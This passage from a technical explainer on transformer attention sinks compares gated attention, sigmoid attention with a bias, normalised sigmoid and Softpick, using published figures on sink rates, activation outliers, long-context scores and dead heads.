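The gate also has to close for particular heads at particular tokens. A gate with the same setting for every input cannot do this, and a gate shared by all heads cannot switch off one head while leaving another on. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found the same pattern in separate training runs. Gates that depended on the current residual stream removed the sinks, but gates that depended only on a token's position or initial embedding left strong sinks.

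A gate on the values depends on the token being attended to, so it cannot switch a head off for one query and leave it on for another. Adding this gate cut the largest activation to 125, but the first token still received nearly 30% of attention. The gate can shrink the sink's value directly, which may be why the model no longer needed massive activations to do so. The model had sinks without the usual outliers, as did the toy models that Guo and colleagues trained with SGD.

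Raschka points out in *gated attention* that the gate acts after the softmax and does not directly alter the attention weights. The first token loses its attention because training reaches a different solution. A nearly closed gate also weakens the training signal to the logits. With the gate at 0.01, the gradient reaching them through the head's output is a hundred times smaller, so training does much less to widen the gap between logits. However, the experiment measured attention and activations but not logits, so a gated head's logits could be at any level.

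### Gates in long texts and in released models

Qiu and colleagues also compared gated and ordinary models on RULER, a set of long-context tests. Both models had 32,000-token contexts after further training, and at that length they scored almost the same. The researchers then extended the context to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the rotary position encoding, without more training:

| Length of test | Ordinary model | Gated model |
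|---|---|---|
| 32,000, before the extension | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| 4,000, after the extension | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 32,000, after the extension | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 128,000, after the extension | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Their suggested explanation is that the ordinary model relies on sinks, which the new position encoding disturbs, while the gate is less affected. A smaller reason is that going from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens raises the logit gap needed for a 99% no-op by about 1.4, whereas a gate's setting doesn't depend directly on the number of tokens. Length cannot be the main problem, though, because the ordinary model's score at 32,000 tokens halved after the extension. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cautions that these tests stop at 128,000 tokens and 15 billion parameters, and that newer deployed models differ in context length and architecture.

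Developers soon adopted the design. According to the published abstract of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qwen3-Next uses the most effective version of the gate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 uses it in the quarter of its layers that have full attention. Trinity Large, which Arcee AI released in January 2026, also has gated attention (Raschka, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026).

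Removing no-op sinks may encourage broadcast sinks, which add the same substantial vector to many patches. Fesser and colleagues trained large vision transformers with and without the gate. Gating reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but raised broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. One possible reason is that a gate can control how much of the shared vector each patch receives, which makes broadcasting more useful.

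The researchers then gave the gated model a separate route for shared information, which combines all the patches into one vector and adds an adjustable amount of it back to each patch. They also penalised attention layers for adding the same vector everywhere. Broadcast sinks fell to 0.53 per image, while no-op sinks stayed near zero. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, changed little: it was 60.2% in the ordinary model, 61.0% with gating and 60.6% with both changes.

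These results are a reason to be cautious about the language models. The figures from Qiu and colleagues count only attention to the first token, so they would not show a broadcast sink on a later token.

### Sigmoid attention and its negative bias

Sigmoid attention dispenses with the shared denominator. Each token's weight depends only on its own logit and a bias b that applies to every token:

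aⱼ = σ(zⱼ + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zⱼ − b))

Without normalisation, the attention weights can sum to almost zero or to far more than one. They are not shift-invariant, so a head can switch off by pushing every logit far below zero. With no bias, giving 1,000 tokens a total weight of 1% requires equal logits of about −11.5, the same as with softmax1.

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, recommend adding a bias of b = −ln n to the logits for a text of n tokens. Logits are typically near zero at the start of training, so without a bias the sigmoid gives every token a weight of about 0.5. Over 1,000 tokens these weights sum to about 500, whereas softmax weights sum to 1. If the value vectors have length 5 and point in unrelated directions, the head's output has a typical length of 79. With b = −ln 1,000 ≈ −6.9, each weight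 starts at about 0.001 and the output's typical length falls to about 0.16, the same as for uniform softmax attention.

Ramapuram and colleagues identified these large early outputs as the main reason sigmoid attention had trained poorly. In one-layer language models with texts of up to 4,096 tokens, it did worse than softmax until they corrected the problem. One remedy was ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers the logits of distant tokens. For rotary encoding, they used a bias of −10. With such corrections, sigmoid attention matched softmax on language, speech and image tasks. Most of the image models did not need the bias.

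The bias does part of the work of switching a head off. For 1,000 tokens with a total weight of 1%, the raw logits are:

| Bias b | Raw logit of each token |
|---|---|
| 0 | −11.5 |
| −6.9 | −4.6 |
| −10 | −1.5 |

With a bias of −10 and raw logits of zero, the total weight on 1,000 tokens is 4.5%. The head is therefore nearly off by default and has to raise a token's logit to read from it. Even in this design, where a head switches off when its biased logits are low in absolute terms, a dormant head may have raw logits only slightly below zero.

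### What happens when normalisation returns

Gu and colleagues used sigmoid attention to test whether sinks come from the exponential in softmax or from dividing by the total. They trained the same small Llama-style models as in their experiments with extra keys, without a bias in the sigmoid.

| Attention | Do the weights sum to one? | Heads with a first-token sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
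| Sigmoid | No | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the total | Yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |

They divided each of the unnormalised model's weights by the total only when counting sinks, so that the percentages were comparable. The low sink rate is therefore not just a result of small weights. Replacing the sigmoid with a different function, also without normalisation, gave a sink rate of 0.80%.

Restoring normalisation brought the sink back, even with the sigmoid still in place. When all the logits are very negative, the sigmoid is almost the same as the exponential, so lowering them all by the same amount hardly changes the normalised weights, as in an ordinary softmax.

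A strong sink in this normalised version does require negative logits on the other tokens, because the sigmoid cannot exceed 1 and raising the sink's logit helps only up to a point. If there are 1,000 other tokens with equal logits, those logits must be −11.5 or lower for the sink to get 99% of the attention. But the head still needs the sink, because low logits on the other tokens would not switch the head off if the sink's logit fell too.

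The effect persisted in models with one billion parameters, where sigmoid attention without normalisation reduced the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46%. Its loss was slightly higher than that of softmax (3.10 compared with 3.07), whereas in the small model it had been slightly lower.

Massive activations also disappeared at both sizes, which is a problem for the fourth step of the hypothesis in *Quantizable Transformers*. Like softmax, a sigmoid never reaches exactly zero, so an idle head can always reduce its output a little by lowering its logits further. If the pressure to keep lowering logits were enough to create outliers, these models should have them too. Their absence suggests that the requirement for weights to sum to one matters more. But Gu and colleagues looked for an unusually long vector at the first token, so they could have missed smaller outliers elsewhere.

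### Softpick

Zuhri and colleagues designed Softpick to combine exact zeros with weights that need not sum to one:

aⱼ = max(exp(zⱼ) − 1, 0) / (|exp(z₁) − 1| + … + |exp(zₙ) − 1|)

Unlike in ordinary attention, the sign of a logit matters here. A token with a negative logit gets a weight of exactly zero, but it still adds to the denominator. If every logit is negative, the head outputs zero, whether the logits are −0.1 or −100, so it doesn't need large negative logits to switch off.

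Large negative logits can even be harmful. Suppose one token matches the query and has a logit of 5, while 1,000 irrelevant tokens have equal negative logits:

| Logit of each irrelevant token | Weight on the matching token |
|---|---|
| −0.01 | 94% |
| −1 | 19% |
| −5 | 13% |

The irrelevant tokens receive no attention in any row, but they dilute the weight on the matching token. To read from the matching token at full strength, the head should keep the irrelevant tokens' logits just below zero.

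Zuhri and colleagues trained Llama-style models of two sizes for 100,000 steps each:

| Model | Heads with a first-token sink | Kurtosis of activations |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million parameters, softmax | 63.41% | 33,511 |
| 340 million parameters, Softpick | 0.00% | 341 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, softmax | 14.96% | 74,457 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, Softpick | 0.00% | 2,193 |

In the smaller Softpick model, more than 99% of the attention weights were exactly zero. Some heads that had attended mostly to the sink under softmax gave every token zero weight on one sample text and attended to a few specific tokens on others.

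The shorter runs that tested softmax1 help separate the effect of exact zeros from the effect of letting attention weights sum to less than one. These runs also included a "rectified-only" version, which removes tokens with negative logits from the denominator as well, so the remaining weights sum to one whenever any logit is positive.

| Attention | Heads with a first-token sink | Kurtosis of activations |
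|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.89% | 6,453 |
| Rectified-only | 25.60% | 11,055 |
| Gated attention | 2.00% | 136 |
| Softpick | 0.00% | 282 |

The rectified-only model could give tokens a weight of exactly zero, but it kept most of its sinks and had more extreme activations than the softmax model. Gated attention almost never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, yet it nearly removed the sinks and had the least extreme activations. Exact zeros are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to remove outliers. Together with the sigmoid attention results, this suggests that Bondarenko and colleagues were right to link outliers to idle heads but overemphasised the softmax's inability to reach zero.

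Softpick has not scaled well so far. At 340 million parameters its final training loss was within 0.004 of softmax's, but at 1.8 billion the difference grew to 0.12. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the larger Softpick model scored 43.5% and the softmax model 49.4%. Zuhri and colleagues used the same training settings for Softpick and softmax, so settings chosen for Softpick might narrow the gap.

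One of the two explanations they propose is that matching tokens become more diluted as texts grow longer. Rescaling the logits to counter this dilution did not improve retrieval from long texts.

The other explanation is that some heads switch off and rarely switch back on. When all of a query's logits are negative, a small change in any of them leaves every weight at zero, so that query provides no gradient to the head's queries, keys or values. This stops the logits from drifting ever lower, but the head can learn only from queries for which it is active. Zuhri and colleagues called a head dead if its output was practically zero on at least 95% of tokens. The share of dead heads peaked 10,000 steps into training, at 17% in the smaller model and 43% in the larger one, and fell to 9% and 21% by the end.

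Many of the smaller model's "dead" heads were still useful. Removing them raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 26.5 to 65.4, so they must have mattered on the few tokens where they were active. Removing the larger model's dead heads raised its perplexity only from 20.9 to 21.5. About a fifth of the larger model's heads contributed very little, which may explain part of its poorer performance.
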